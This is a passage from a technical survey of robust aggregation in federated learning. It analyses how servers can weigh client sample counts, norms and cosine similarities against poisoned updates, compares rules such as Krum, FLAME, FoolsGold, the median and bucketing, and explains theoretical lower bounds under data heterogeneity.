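The results below are MNIST accuracies at the largest exaggerated count tested, which was still below the largest honest count. In the subtle attack, malicious updates stay close to the honest average. The column for ignoring counts shows the best of five rules for each attack, which a real server couldn't pick in advance.

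| Data and attack | Ignore counts | Trust counts, limit norms | Truncate counts | FedRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID, swapped labels | 98.65 | 96.56 | 96.93 | 98.66 |
| IID, subtle attack | 93.16 | 19.67 | 72.85 | 99.28 |
| Non-IID, swapped labels | 98.49 | 95.81 | 87.28 | 95.31 |
| Non-IID, subtle attack | 89.87 | 19.98 | 44.93 | 99.04 |

FedRA did best in both subtle attacks, where limiting norms while trusting counts failed badly. It did poorly in the third row. Most non-IID clients had examples of only one digit, so a large honest client could be far from nearly all the others, and Yi and colleagues found that the rule was likely to remove such clients. A hospital with many patients and an unusual specialism could have the same problem.

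Their proof that false counts can't increase the error without limit assumes IID data. It also assumes that each malicious count is smaller than the combined counts of a specified group of honest clients, so it doesn't cover the ten-million claim. The proof sets $\gamma$ to 0.5, but they used 0.1 in the experiments.

### Estimating the count from the update

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, try to recover the count itself. Their method, FedDua, starts from the fact that the total change in the model equals the learning rate times the sum of the gradients along the way. For one pass, the number of steps is therefore roughly

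$$R \approx \frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert}{\eta\,\lVert \bar g \rVert\,\alpha}$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient during training and $\alpha$ is now a correction factor, unrelated to Portnoy and colleagues' malicious fraction. Multiplying $R$ by the batch size gives the number of examples. A small extra network on the client predicts $\alpha$, and the server compares the prediction with a distribution it learned beforehand. If $\alpha$ looks wrong, the server replaces the reported count with its estimate.

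| Input | Where it comes from | Can the client falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Update, $\Delta$ | The client | Yes |
| Learning rate and batch size | The server prescribes them | The client can use others |
| Average gradient, $\bar g$ | The client | Yes |
| Correction factor, $\alpha$, and the network's parameters | The client | Yes |
| Expected distribution of $\alpha$ | The server's own training runs | No |

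The average gradient is the most serious weakness. With plain gradient descent, it equals minus the update divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of steps. The server already has the update and has prescribed the learning rate, so from $\bar g$ it learns only the client's reported number of steps. If C's update has norm 5, the learning rate is 0.1, the batch size is 10 and $\alpha$ is 1, an average gradient of norm 2.5 implies 200 examples and one of norm 0.28 implies about 1,800.

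Checking $\alpha$ doesn't let the server verify how many examples a client used. The client trains the network that predicts $\alpha$, using a loss that contains the client's own count. Wu and colleagues also report that $\alpha$ has a similar distribution for different amounts of data, so a plausible value is weak evidence for any particular amount.

In the FedDua experiments, 10 of 100 clients took part in each round, and one client tripled its reported count. This lowered FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.58%, and FedDua removed nearly all of the loss. The experiments did not test a client that also falsified $\alpha$ or the average gradient. FedDua may well catch a client that changes only the count and leaves the rest of the software alone, but such a client is a much weaker opponent than a Byzantine one. *Mosaic* (2025) suggests checking counts against the quality of other models that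 clients upload, which again compares one submission from a client with another.

### Ignoring the counts

A server can avoid the problem by giving every client the same weight. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) does this because reported counts are hard to verify. In the toy round, the average becomes (1.33, 3.67) whatever count C reports.

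The server is then training for a different goal, the average of the clients' losses:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_k(w)$$

where $K$ is the number of clients. Every client now counts equally, so examples do not. If one hospital has 10 scans and another has 1,000, each scan at the first has 100 times the influence of a scan at the second. Shi and colleagues' dishonest clients obtained exactly this advantage by lying, and equal weights would have given it to them for free. Equal weights also reward anyone who can enrol several times, which is easier with phones than with hospitals.

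Whether ignoring the counts reduces accuracy depends on the federation. Portnoy and colleagues found that it did when nobody was attacking, especially with the median. Yi and colleagues found the same, but their client sizes were extremely uneven. The average MNIST client had about 20 images and the largest had 6,820. In such a federation, equal weights give most of the influence to clients with almost no data.

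Gwardys and colleagues got the opposite result with 20 clients whose datasets were closer in size. Compared with weighting by count, equal weights raised accuracy by 0.96 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.37 on a set of pet photographs. On CIFAR-10, the smaller half of the clients went from 34.3% of the weight to 50%. The gains may not carry over to other set-ups, because all clients took part in every round and the pet experiment left about a fifth of the training data unused. But they show that weighting by count isn't always more accurate. Equal weights can also be fairer. *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025) warns that weighting hospitals by size can under-represent the small ones and bias the model towards the largest.

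### What a true count leaves open

Even if the server knew that C had trained on exactly 1,800 scans, the scans could come from 1,800 patients or from 200 patients with nine nearly identical scans each, and half the labels could be wrong. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) lets the server see dataset sizes because they reveal little about what the data contain, so a correct size is poor evidence that the data are good. Cryptographic proofs can tie an update to a dataset that the client fixed in advance, but the checks in *OPFL* (2026), for example, do not try to determine whether that dataset is benign.

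## What do norms and cosine similarities measure, and what do they leave out?

The server can't verify a client's sample count, so it has to judge the client mainly by its update. It can calculate norms and cosine similarities exactly, but several causes affect each number.

### What changes a norm

For a client that takes $R$ steps of plain gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$ and gradients $g_1, \dots, g_R$,

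$$\lVert \Delta \rVert = \eta\,\Big\lVert \sum_{r=1}^{R} g_r \Big\rVert \;\le\; \eta \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lVert g_r \rVert$$

The two sides are equal only if all the gradients point the same way. The norm therefore depends on the learning rate, the number of steps, the size of the gradients and how much the steps reinforce or cancel each other. Gradients tend to be large when the model fits a client's data badly, so a hospital with unusual patients can send a long update after honest training. A client can also multiply its update by any number after training.

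In the toy round, client C's norm of 5 is consistent with all of these explanations. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on a gradient of norm 50 gives an update of norm 5. Ten steps on gradients of norm 5 that all point the same way give the same norm, and so does multiplying an update of (−0.3, 0.4) by ten.

The normal length of an update also changes during training. In *FLAME*, a defence against backdoors, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) found on three datasets that honest updates became shorter in later rounds. A fixed limit that suits round 10 may therefore be far too high in round 500.

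### What clipping guarantees

Norm clipping shortens any update that is longer than a bound $M$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$\Delta_k \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / M)}$$

If $K$ clients have equal weight, each one then contributes a vector of norm at most $M/K$ to the average. Suppose C sends (−30, 40), ten times its original update. The average of the three updates becomes (−7.67, 15.67). With $M = 5$, the server shrinks C's update back to (−3, 4), and the average returns to (1.33, 3.67). But this limit holds only if the weights are sound. If the server weights by reported counts and C claims 1,800 examples, C can still contribute a vector of norm 4.5, compared with 1.67 under equal weights.

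Clipping rests on the assumption that a single update needs a large norm to do much damage. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, using digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round, one of them malicious. The malicious client tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2. Clipping norms to 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but clipping them to 5 was not enough without added noise. The useful range was narrow, and the researchers gave no method for finding it.

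FLAME sets the bound in each round to the median of all the clients' norms. If most clients are honest, the median lies between the smallest and largest honest norms. But about half the clients exceed the bound in any round, so the server also shortens many honest updates.

Clipping limits an update's norm regardless of its direction. With a bound of 5, the server would accept (−3, 4), (5, 0) and (0, −5) unchanged. The bound also applies to each round separately, so small updates in the same direction add up over hundreds of rounds.

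### What changes a cosine

Multiplying an update by a positive number does not change its cosine similarity to other updates. This is why Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, chose cosine similarity over distance for their defence, FoolsGold. They point out that the norms of honest updates vary with each client's learning rate, which the server does not control. They also argue that an attacker can freely change an update's norm but can't change its direction without making the attack less effective.

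The direction of an update depends on the client's examples and labels, how they were randomly batched, how long the client trained, and the loss it minimised. The same cosine similarity can represent different amounts of disagreement between two clients, depending on the size of the model.

The cosine between two independent random directions in $d$ dimensions is 0 on average, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. If the axes are rotated so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the unit vector in the second direction. The squares of that vector's $d$ entries add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The typical size is 0.71 for the toy model's two parameters but only about 0.0008 for the 1.7-million-parameter digit model that McMahan and colleagues trained. In a model of that size, two updates with a cosine of 0.1 are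 84 degrees apart, yet their cosine is about 130 times the typical size for random directions.

Honest updates can have cosines this low. Suppose each update consists of a part that all clients share and an individual part that is $r$ times as long, with the individual parts independent of one another. In a large model the individual parts are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine of two updates is about

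$$\frac{1}{1 + r^2}$$

With $r = 3$ this is 0.1, even though both clients are moving the model towards the same goal. Smaller batches make the random part of an update larger, which lowers the cosine similarity between honest clients' updates.

Adding up a client's updates over several rounds cancels some of this randomness. If the shared part keeps its direction for $T$ rounds, it grows by a factor of $T$ while the random part grows by only $\sqrt{T}$, and the cosine rises to $1/(1 + r^2/T)$. A cosine of 0.1 in a single round becomes 0.5 after nine rounds. FoolsGold compares such running totals for this reason. Summing doesn't remove the differences caused by a client's own data, because they recur every round.

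### From cosines to distances

Many defences use the distance between two updates instead of the angle. The norms and the cosine already determine that distance:

$$\lVert a - b \rVert^2 = \lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert b \rVert^2 - 2\,\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert \cos(a, b)$$

The squared distance between A and C is 25 + 25 − 50 × 0.28 = 36, which matches the distance of 6 between (3, 4) and (−3, 4). It is 2 between A and B and 50 between B and C.

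*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single Byzantine client can make any weighted average take any value, and then proposes Krum, the best-known rule built on distances. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the round's $n$ clients are Byzantine. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ nearest other updates. It then uses the update with the lowest total and discards the rest. By the identity above, these totals depend only on norms and pairwise cosines.

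Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, so with three clients $f$ must be 0 and the rule offers no protection. The server can still compute each client's score, which here is the squared distance to its nearest neighbour: 2 for A, 2 for B and 36 for C. Krum breaks the tie between A and B by choosing the client with the smallest identifier, so the server applies A's update, (3, 4).

Krum judges updates by their closeness to one another, which assumes that honest updates are independent draws scattered tightly around the true gradient. With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, its proof requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be less than a sixth of the gradient's norm. By the formula in the previous section, two honest updates would then have a cosine of about 0.97. Larger batches can reduce random scatter, but they can't remove differences between hospitals'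 patients. The condition also gets harder to meet late in training, when the true gradient shrinks.

In practice many people prefer MultiKrum, which averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it is robust. They measure a rule $F$ by its worst-case error relative to the differences among honest clients:

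$$\kappa^* = \sup \frac{\lVert F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}$$

Here $S$ is the set of $n - f$ honest updates and $\bar{x}_S$ is their average. The worst case covers every possible set of updates and every choice of which ones are honest. For ten clients, two of them Byzantine, no rule can have a $\kappa^*$ below 0.33. The bounds put $\kappa^*$ between 1 and 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.3 and 4.4 for MultiKrum when it averages eight updates.

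The denominator measures how much honest clients differ, so the permitted error grows with heterogeneity. A $\kappa^*$ of 4.4 allows an error of up to 2.1 times the honest spread. If the spread is more than about half the length of the honest average, the guarantee no longer rules out a result that points the opposite way. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a general gap in Krum and the median, because limiting the distance from the correct average doesn't ensure that the result points in a similar direction.

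### What a common rotation leaves unchanged

Turn all three toy updates by 90 degrees, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$:

| | Original round | Rotated round |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| B | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) |
| C | (−3, 4) | (−4, −3) |
| Norms | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Cosines (A–B, A–C, B–C) | 0.96, 0.28, 0 | 0.96, 0.28, 0 |
| Average, with C at half the weight | (0.25, 3.75) | (−3.75, 0.25) |

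The original round mainly raises the second parameter, while the rotated round mainly lowers the first. Every norm, cosine and distance is the same in both rounds, so Krum would pick client A with the same score each time.

The same holds for any number of clients and parameters. A rotation is multiplication by a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$, and

$$(Qa) \cdot (Qb) = a^\top Q^\top Q\, b = a \cdot b$$

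Norms and cosine similarities depend only on the inner products of the updates, so rotating all the updates together or reversing every one leaves both measures unchanged. They are therefore the same for a round in which every client reduces its loss and a round in which every client takes the exact opposite step.

A server that uses only norms and cosine similarities can't determine which parameters changed or how the model will now behave. It can detect that a group of clients sent similar updates, but not whether the change they share is useful or harmful. With 50 clients and 1.7 million parameters, the server reduces 85 million numbers to 50 norms and 1,225 cosine similarities.

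The server still has the updates and can examine them in other ways. It can also compare each update with a fixed direction, such as an update computed on trusted data. That comparison rules out some rotations, but in a large model a great many others leave the reference direction unchanged.

### One parameter at a time

The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so they don't use distances between whole vectors. The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter. In the toy round, the first parameter's values are −3, 3 and 4, and the second's are 3, 4 and 4, so the result is (3, 4). This is A's update, but in general the result need not match any client's. The trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest fraction $\beta$ of each parameter's values, then averages the rest. With three clients and $\beta = 1/3$, it also gives (3, 4).

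Both rules assume that the middle of the values is safe to use, without deciding which client is malicious. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proved this for machines whose data all come from one distribution. For the trimmed mean, the server must choose a $\beta$ that is at least the fraction of Byzantine machines and less than one half. The median doesn't require knowing that fraction in advance, but the honest values must not be too skewed.

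When clients differ, the values they send for a parameter are often lopsided. If only one hospital in ten treats a rare disease, nine may send a change near 0 for a parameter that matters for diagnosing it, while the tenth sends 10. The mean is about 1 and the median is about 0. Using the median discards the only evidence about the disease, just as it would discard the 10 if the tenth hospital were malicious.

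Small errors also accumulate across parameters. If each of $d$ parameters is off by $\delta$, the whole update is off by $\delta\sqrt{d}$. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if honest gradients are known only to have bounded variance in every direction, the worst-case error of both rules is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the best achievable. For 1.7 million parameters, that factor is about 1,300.

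### Is it suspicious to be alike or to be different?

Krum and the median favour updates or values near the others. FLAME applies the same preference to angles:

1. The server computes the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of clients.
2. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for a dense group containing more than half of them. The server drops every client outside it.
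3. It clips the remaining updates to the median norm of the round.
4. It averages them with equal weights and adds random noise in proportion to the clipping bound.

The third and fourth steps are there because the first two can miss attackers. Nguyen and colleagues accept that some backdoored models will match honest ones in both angle and length, and rely on the noise to remove the backdoors that remain. Their proof that this works covers only linear models.

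In FLAME's pseudocode, the cosines compare the clients' complete models, although the text describes them as comparing updates. If the shared model were (30, 40), A and C would return (33, 44) and (27, 44). The cosine of these two models is 0.996, while the cosine of the updates is 0.28. HDBSCAN adapts to the density of the points, so it may still separate A and C, but a fixed threshold designed for updates would not.

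GShield (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) also relies on the dense majority being honest. It begins with "safe rounds," which it assumes have no attackers. In these rounds, the server groups updates by cosine similarity, takes the largest dense group as honest, and records the mean and variance of that group's similarity scores. In later rounds, the server excludes updates whose scores don't fit that record.

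FoolsGold does the opposite. It is aimed at sybils, which are multiple clients run by one attacker. Because they share a goal, Fung and colleagues expect their updates to be more alike than those of honest clients, each with its own data. The procedure is:

1. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far.
2. It computes the cosines between these totals, if desired using only the output-layer parameters that matter most to predictions.
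3. When it scores a client, it reduces that client's cosine with any other client that has a closer match elsewhere. This is meant to spare honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil.
4. Each client's weight is 1 minus its highest remaining cosine. The server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, then pushes them towards 0 or 1.

If the toy round is the first, A and B each have a highest cosine of 0.96 and get a weight of 0.04. The third step reduces C's cosine with A from 0.28 to 0.08, which gives C a weight of 0.92. The fourth step changes the weights to 0 for A and B and 1 for C, so FoolsGold keeps only C, which Krum and FLAME would discard.

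| Rule | Treatment of the toy round | Combined update | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping, $M = 5$ | Keeps all three | (1.33, 3.67) | Harmful updates are long |
| Krum, $f = 0$ | Uses only A | (3, 4) | Honest updates lie close to one gradient |
| Median | Takes middle values | (3, 4) | The middle value of each parameter is safe |
| Trimmed mean, $\beta = 1/3$ | Drops highest and lowest values | (3, 4) | The same, with a known limit on bad clients |
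| FLAME | Keeps A and B | (3.5, 3.5), plus noise | An honest majority points in similar directions |
| FoolsGold | Keeps only C | (−3, 4) | Attackers are more alike than honest clients |

*STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, August 2026) uses both readings in one method. The first test reduces each client's last-layer update to two numbers and splits the clients into two clusters. It marks the cluster with the higher average cosine as potentially malicious, on the grounds that attackers share a goal. The second test compares each client's update with a moving average of its past ones and treats the smaller group as suspect, because attackers are probably a minority. The first test always produces two clusters, so it will mark a group of honest clients even in a round without attackers. Nguyen and colleagues criticise other two-cluster defences for much the same reason.

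Treating similar updates as suspicious makes sense when one attacker runs several clients and honest clients hold different data. Fung and colleagues found that FoolsGold blocked most of an attack even with 990 malicious clients and ten honest ones, a setting where no rule that trusts the majority could work. FoolsGold also worked when honest clients drew from the same pool of images, because random batches kept their updates sufficiently different. It performed worst against a single malicious client, because no other malicious client was sending similar updates. It can also penalise honest clients with similar data, as it did to one client in a test on network traffic.

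Trusting the majority makes sense when most clients in the round are honest and their updates form one group. Both conditions can fail without any unusual attack. If half the hospitals treat children and half treat adults, the honest updates may form two groups, with no majority. When honest updates vary a lot and malicious ones vary little, the malicious ones are closest to their neighbours. In Fung and colleagues' tests, MultiKrum removed honest clients in this situation even though the server knew the exact number of attackers.

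Honest clients can also be a majority overall but a minority among the clients with examples of a particular class. In one of their experiments without a defence, ten honest clients each held the images of a different digit, and two malicious clients held 1s labelled as 7s. The malicious clients outnumbered the one honest client that held 1s, and the final model classified 96.2% of 1s as 7s.

The server has no standard for how similar honest updates should be. GShield's safe rounds would provide one if they had no attackers and honest clients behaved much the same afterwards. Without one, A and B's cosine similarity of 0.96 could come from two hospitals with similar patients or from one attacker with two accounts.

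### What per-layer measurements recover

Another weakness of whole-vector measurements is that layers with many parameters dominate the norm and the cosine, whether or not they matter most to the model's predictions. A large change in a few parameters may hardly affect either measurement. In a small image model described in *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025), one dense layer had about ten times as many parameters as a convolutional layer.

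If a model has one layer of 1,000,000 parameters and another of 10,000, an update that changes every parameter by 0.001 has norm 1 in the large layer and 0.1 in the small one. If a second client sends the same update but with every change in the small layer reversed, the two updates have equal norms and a cosine similarity of 0.98, although their cosine similarity on the small layer alone is −1. Doubling the small layer's changes would double that layer's norm but increase the norm of the whole update by only 1.5%.

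García-Márquez and colleagues therefore apply a rule such as Krum to each layer separately and join the results. They replace ordinary distance with cosine distance and, because cosine distance doesn't depend on length, also clip updates to the median norm. They prove that applying a rule layer by layer preserves its Byzantine resilience, and in their image experiments the full method raised accuracy by up to 16%. However, layerwise Krum can take one layer from client A and the next from client C, producing a combination that no client trained or tested.

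STAR-FL examines only the last layer, which takes less computation than examining every layer. It uses the last layer because Tabassum and Wu expect backdoor attackers to change mainly the part of the network that assigns labels. But the clustering test can't detect a harmful change in an earlier layer.

Per-layer measurements also narrow the rotation problem. They would reveal a rotation that moved changes from one layer to another, but not one that rotated all the clients' updates within a layer. If each layer had only one parameter, the norm would give the size of the change and the value itself would give its sign, so the server would be reading the update entry by entry. It would still have to run the model on some data to find out how those changes affect the model's predictions.

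## Can the server tell a poisoned update from an unusual honest one?

Suppose nine of the ten hospitals from the median example send a change of 0 for some parameter, and the tenth sends 10. The server receives the same ten numbers whether the tenth is the only hospital that treats a rare disease or somebody there is trying to damage the model.

### Two situations with the same messages

The server is meant to estimate the average of the honest clients' updates. That average is 1 if all ten hospitals are honest and 0 if the tenth is malicious. The server receives the same ten messages in both cases, so any rule it uses gives the same output. No single output can be less than 0.5 away from both 0 and 1, so the server's error is at least 0.5 in one of the two cases.

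| Rule | Output | Error if all are honest | Error if the tenth is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Median or Krum | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Halfway between | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the general case, let a fraction $\delta$ of the clients send $v$ and the rest send 0. The right answer is $\delta v$ if everyone is honest and 0 if that fraction is malicious, so the error is at least $\delta v/2$ in one of them. When all the clients are honest, the variance of their updates is $\zeta^2 = \delta(1-\delta)v^2$, which is a measure of heterogeneity. Substituting it gives

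$$\text{squared error} \;\ge\; \frac{\delta^2 v^2}{4} \;=\; \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and $v = 10$, $\zeta$ is 3 and the squared error is at least 0.25, so the error is at least 0.5, as before. The server can't lower this minimum by choosing its estimate at random. For example, if it tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 1, its expected squared error is 0.5 in both situations, twice the minimum.

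The bound applies to a server that can rule out neither an unusual honest update nor a malicious one. If the server knew that honest hospitals never differ by more than 2 on this parameter, it could rule out the first situation and discard the 10. It could average all the updates if it knew that nobody was malicious.

Robust rules need an honest majority. Suppose half the clients send 0 and half send $v$. Either half could be the honest one, so the error can be $v/2$ even though the honest clients all send the same update.

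### Why longer training doesn't help

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that a server can't always correct one round's mistake in later rounds. Its Theorem III applies the two-situation argument to all of training.

Suppose the model has one parameter, $x$. Nine hospitals have the loss $x^2/2$ and the tenth reports updates that fit the loss $x^2/2 - 10x$. If all ten are honest, their average loss is $x^2/2 - x$, which is lowest at $x = 1$. If the tenth is malicious, the average over the nine honest hospitals is $x^2/2$, which is lowest at $x = 0$. A malicious client can answer every request exactly as an honest hospital with the unusual loss would, so the server receives the same messages in both situations. However many rounds it runs, the server ends with a single value of $x$. The gradient of the average honest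 loss there is $x - 1$ if the tenth hospital is honest and $x$ if it is malicious, so its size is at least 0.5 in at least one of the two situations.

The theorem is that for any training algorithm, there are client losses with heterogeneity of at most $\zeta^2$ for which the squared gradient of the honest loss stays at or above a constant times $\delta\zeta^2$. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that a good enough aggregation rule brings the squared gradient down to the same order, so the bound is about as high as it can be.

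In their method, each client sends momentum, a running average of its recent gradients. Like FoolsGold's running totals, this average reduces the random variation between batches but not the differences between hospitals' patients.

### What caution costs when every client is honest

Based on the table of rules, the median and Krum could do harm even in a federation with no attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on MNIST. They included 500 times as many images of the most common digit as of the rarest, then sorted the images by digit and divided them among the clients. Plain averaging reached an accuracy of 98.75%, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%. With evenly mixed data, all three were between 97.7% and 98.8%.

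The test images had the same imbalance, so even the lower scores make the models look better than they were. A model that recognised only the three most common digits would have scored about 87%. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the models trained with the weaker rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

In a second test, the digits were equally common, and five of the 25 clients copied the updates of one honest client. Honest training produced the copied updates, so a test of their contents would find nothing wrong. The server might notice six identical updates, but dropping all six would also exclude the honest client. Under plain averaging, the copying raised that client's share of the weight from 5% to 24%, but accuracy was still 92.73%, against 93.20% when the data were evenly mixed. Accuracy fell to 37.33% with Krum and 64.27% with the median, because the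 copies made one client's narrow data look like the centre of the group.

Averaging beat Krum and the median in both tests only because no client sent an extreme update. A single client can shift an average by any amount, so these results don't justify dropping defences altogether.

### Mixing updates before combining them

Krum and the median fail on skewed data because they depend on there being a typical client, and there may not be one. If about half the clients send −1 and the rest send 1, the average is about 0, but both rules return −1 or 1.

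Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy called bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, puts them into small groups, averages each group, and applies its usual rule to the averages. In the example with −1 and 1, about half of the random pairs average to 0, a quarter to −1 and a quarter to 1, so the median is now 0.

The table shows accuracies with and without buckets of two. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping starts from a guess at the average, shortens any update's deviation from that guess to a set radius if it is longer, and averages the results across all clients. The copying tests ran for 600 steps instead of 4,500, so the two halves of the table are not comparable.

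| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, bucketing | Copying clients | Copying clients, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.75 | 98.74 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 82.60 | 97.34 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.75 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

Bucketing helped Krum and both medians a great deal, but one malicious client spoils its whole bucket. With buckets of two, one bad client in ten becomes one bad bucket in five. Krum's guarantee requires fewer than a quarter of the buckets to be bad. With five copying clients among 25, as many as five of the 13 buckets could contain a copy, which may be why Krum still did so poorly.

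Centred clipping hardly needed the help. It keeps every client's update and limits how far each one can move the result, which works well for the ten hospitals. With a starting guess of 0 and a radius of 5, it shortens the 10 to 5 and returns 0.5, the best possible compromise. But 5 is the right radius only because $v$ is 10. In general, the right radius depends on how much honest clients differ, information the server doesn't have. Karimireddy and colleagues used a simple fixed formula that worked in their experiments, and left choosing the radius automatically as an open problem.

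Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, object that bucketing depends on a random shuffle, which makes the honest inputs more alike on average but can leave the server worse protected when the shuffle is unlucky. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, has no randomness. If the server expects at most $f$ malicious clients among $n$, it replaces each update with the average of the $n - f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a rule such as Krum or the median.

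With the ten hospitals and $f = 1$, the nine updates of 0 stay at 0, and the tenth hospital's update of 10 becomes the average of itself and eight zeros, which is 1.11. The median of the mixed updates is 0, so if the tenth hospital is honest, its evidence about the rare disease is lost.

The usual definition of robustness, the one behind $\kappa^*$, makes this unavoidable. It requires the squared error to be at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates, for every group of $n - f$ clients that could be the honest ones. The nine zeros could be that group, and their variance is 0, so the rule has to return exactly 0. But the honest group could also be the tenth hospital and eight of the others, with an average of 1.11 and a variance of 9.88. The squared error of returning 0 is then 1.23, an eighth of the variance, so no rule can have a $\kappa$ below 1/8 here. The same reasoning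 with $f$ unusual clients gives a minimum $\kappa$ of $f/(n-2f)$.

Krum, the median and the geometric median are far from that minimum when there are few malicious clients, because their guarantees stay at a $\kappa$ of about 1 or more. Nearest-neighbour mixing lowers $\kappa$ to the order of $f/n$ for all three. This improves the worst case, but it does so by following the majority more consistently.

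### How many malicious clients are too many?

Theorem III assumes a fixed limit on how much honest gradients differ throughout training. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that even simple regression can break this assumption. In their example, one honest client's gradient is $\theta$, the parameter value, and the other's is always 0. The variance of the two gradients is $\theta^2/4$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ moves away from 0.

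They therefore let the limit grow with the gradient of the honest clients' average loss:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla F_i - \nabla F_H \rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \nabla F_H \rVert^2$$

Here $H$ is the set of honest clients and $F_H$ is their average loss. $G$ limits how much the clients can disagree where that loss is lowest, and $B$ limits how fast their disagreement can grow elsewhere. In the regression example, the average gradient is $\theta/2$, so $G = 0$ and $B = 1$ fit exactly.

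They proved that when $G$ is above 0, no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless the malicious share is below

$$\frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

This is one half when $B$ is 0, a third when $B^2$ is 1 and a quarter when $B^2$ is 2. Below the limit, the smallest squared gradient that an algorithm can guarantee is

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n - (2+B^2)f}\;G^2$$

With one malicious client among ten, raising $B^2$ from 0 to 7 makes this minimum eight times as large. At $B^2 = 8$, one in ten is already too many.

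The hardest case in the proof has three groups of clients. Two small groups of equal size have losses that rise equally steeply around different points, and everyone else has a nearly flat loss. Either small group could be malicious. The flat majority has little effect on where the honest loss is lowest, so the server in effect has to choose between two groups of equal size.

Hospitals could easily end up in this position. If only one honest hospital treats a certain disease, a single malicious client that sends contrary updates about it leaves the server with one client on each side, no matter how many other clients are honest.

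Allouah and colleagues also measured where defences fail. They trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of only one digit, and between one and nine malicious clients that reversed their gradients. Nearest-neighbour mixing, combined with each of four aggregation rules including Krum and the median, consistently failed once malicious clients made up more than a quarter of the total, well below one half.

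Newer work has mostly made the limits more precise. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) again uses two problems with different solutions, but chooses a robust rule that returns the same result for both. Any training method that sees only the rule's output must then treat them alike. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extended this approach to heterogeneity with both $G$ and $B$. For a rule with coefficient $\kappa$, they proved that the remaining squared gradient can be of the order of

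$$\frac{\kappa\,G^2}{1 - \kappa B^2}$$

A poor rule can therefore lead to a much larger error than the number of malicious clients alone would imply. The proof uses the worst rule with a given $\kappa$, so a particular rule such as the median may do better. Ruan and colleagues also proved that noise from small batches can add a separate error, and that momentum removes this error but not the one caused by heterogeneity.

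Their results match the earlier ones. With 17 clients, very uneven MNIST data, batches of 64 and no attacker, the robust rules still performed noticeably worse than plain averaging, and momentum made almost no difference.

Privacy requirements make this harder. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a lower bound for systems that must both resist malicious clients and limit what the model reveals about any one client. The bound allows for arbitrary data and doesn't depend on the number of examples each client holds, so collecting more scans at every hospital wouldn't lower it.

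### When one model fits every client

All of these bounds depend on honest clients still disagreeing when training has finished. If a single model can fit everybody's data, each honest client's gradient is 0 at the same point, so $G$ is 0 and the minimum error disappears.

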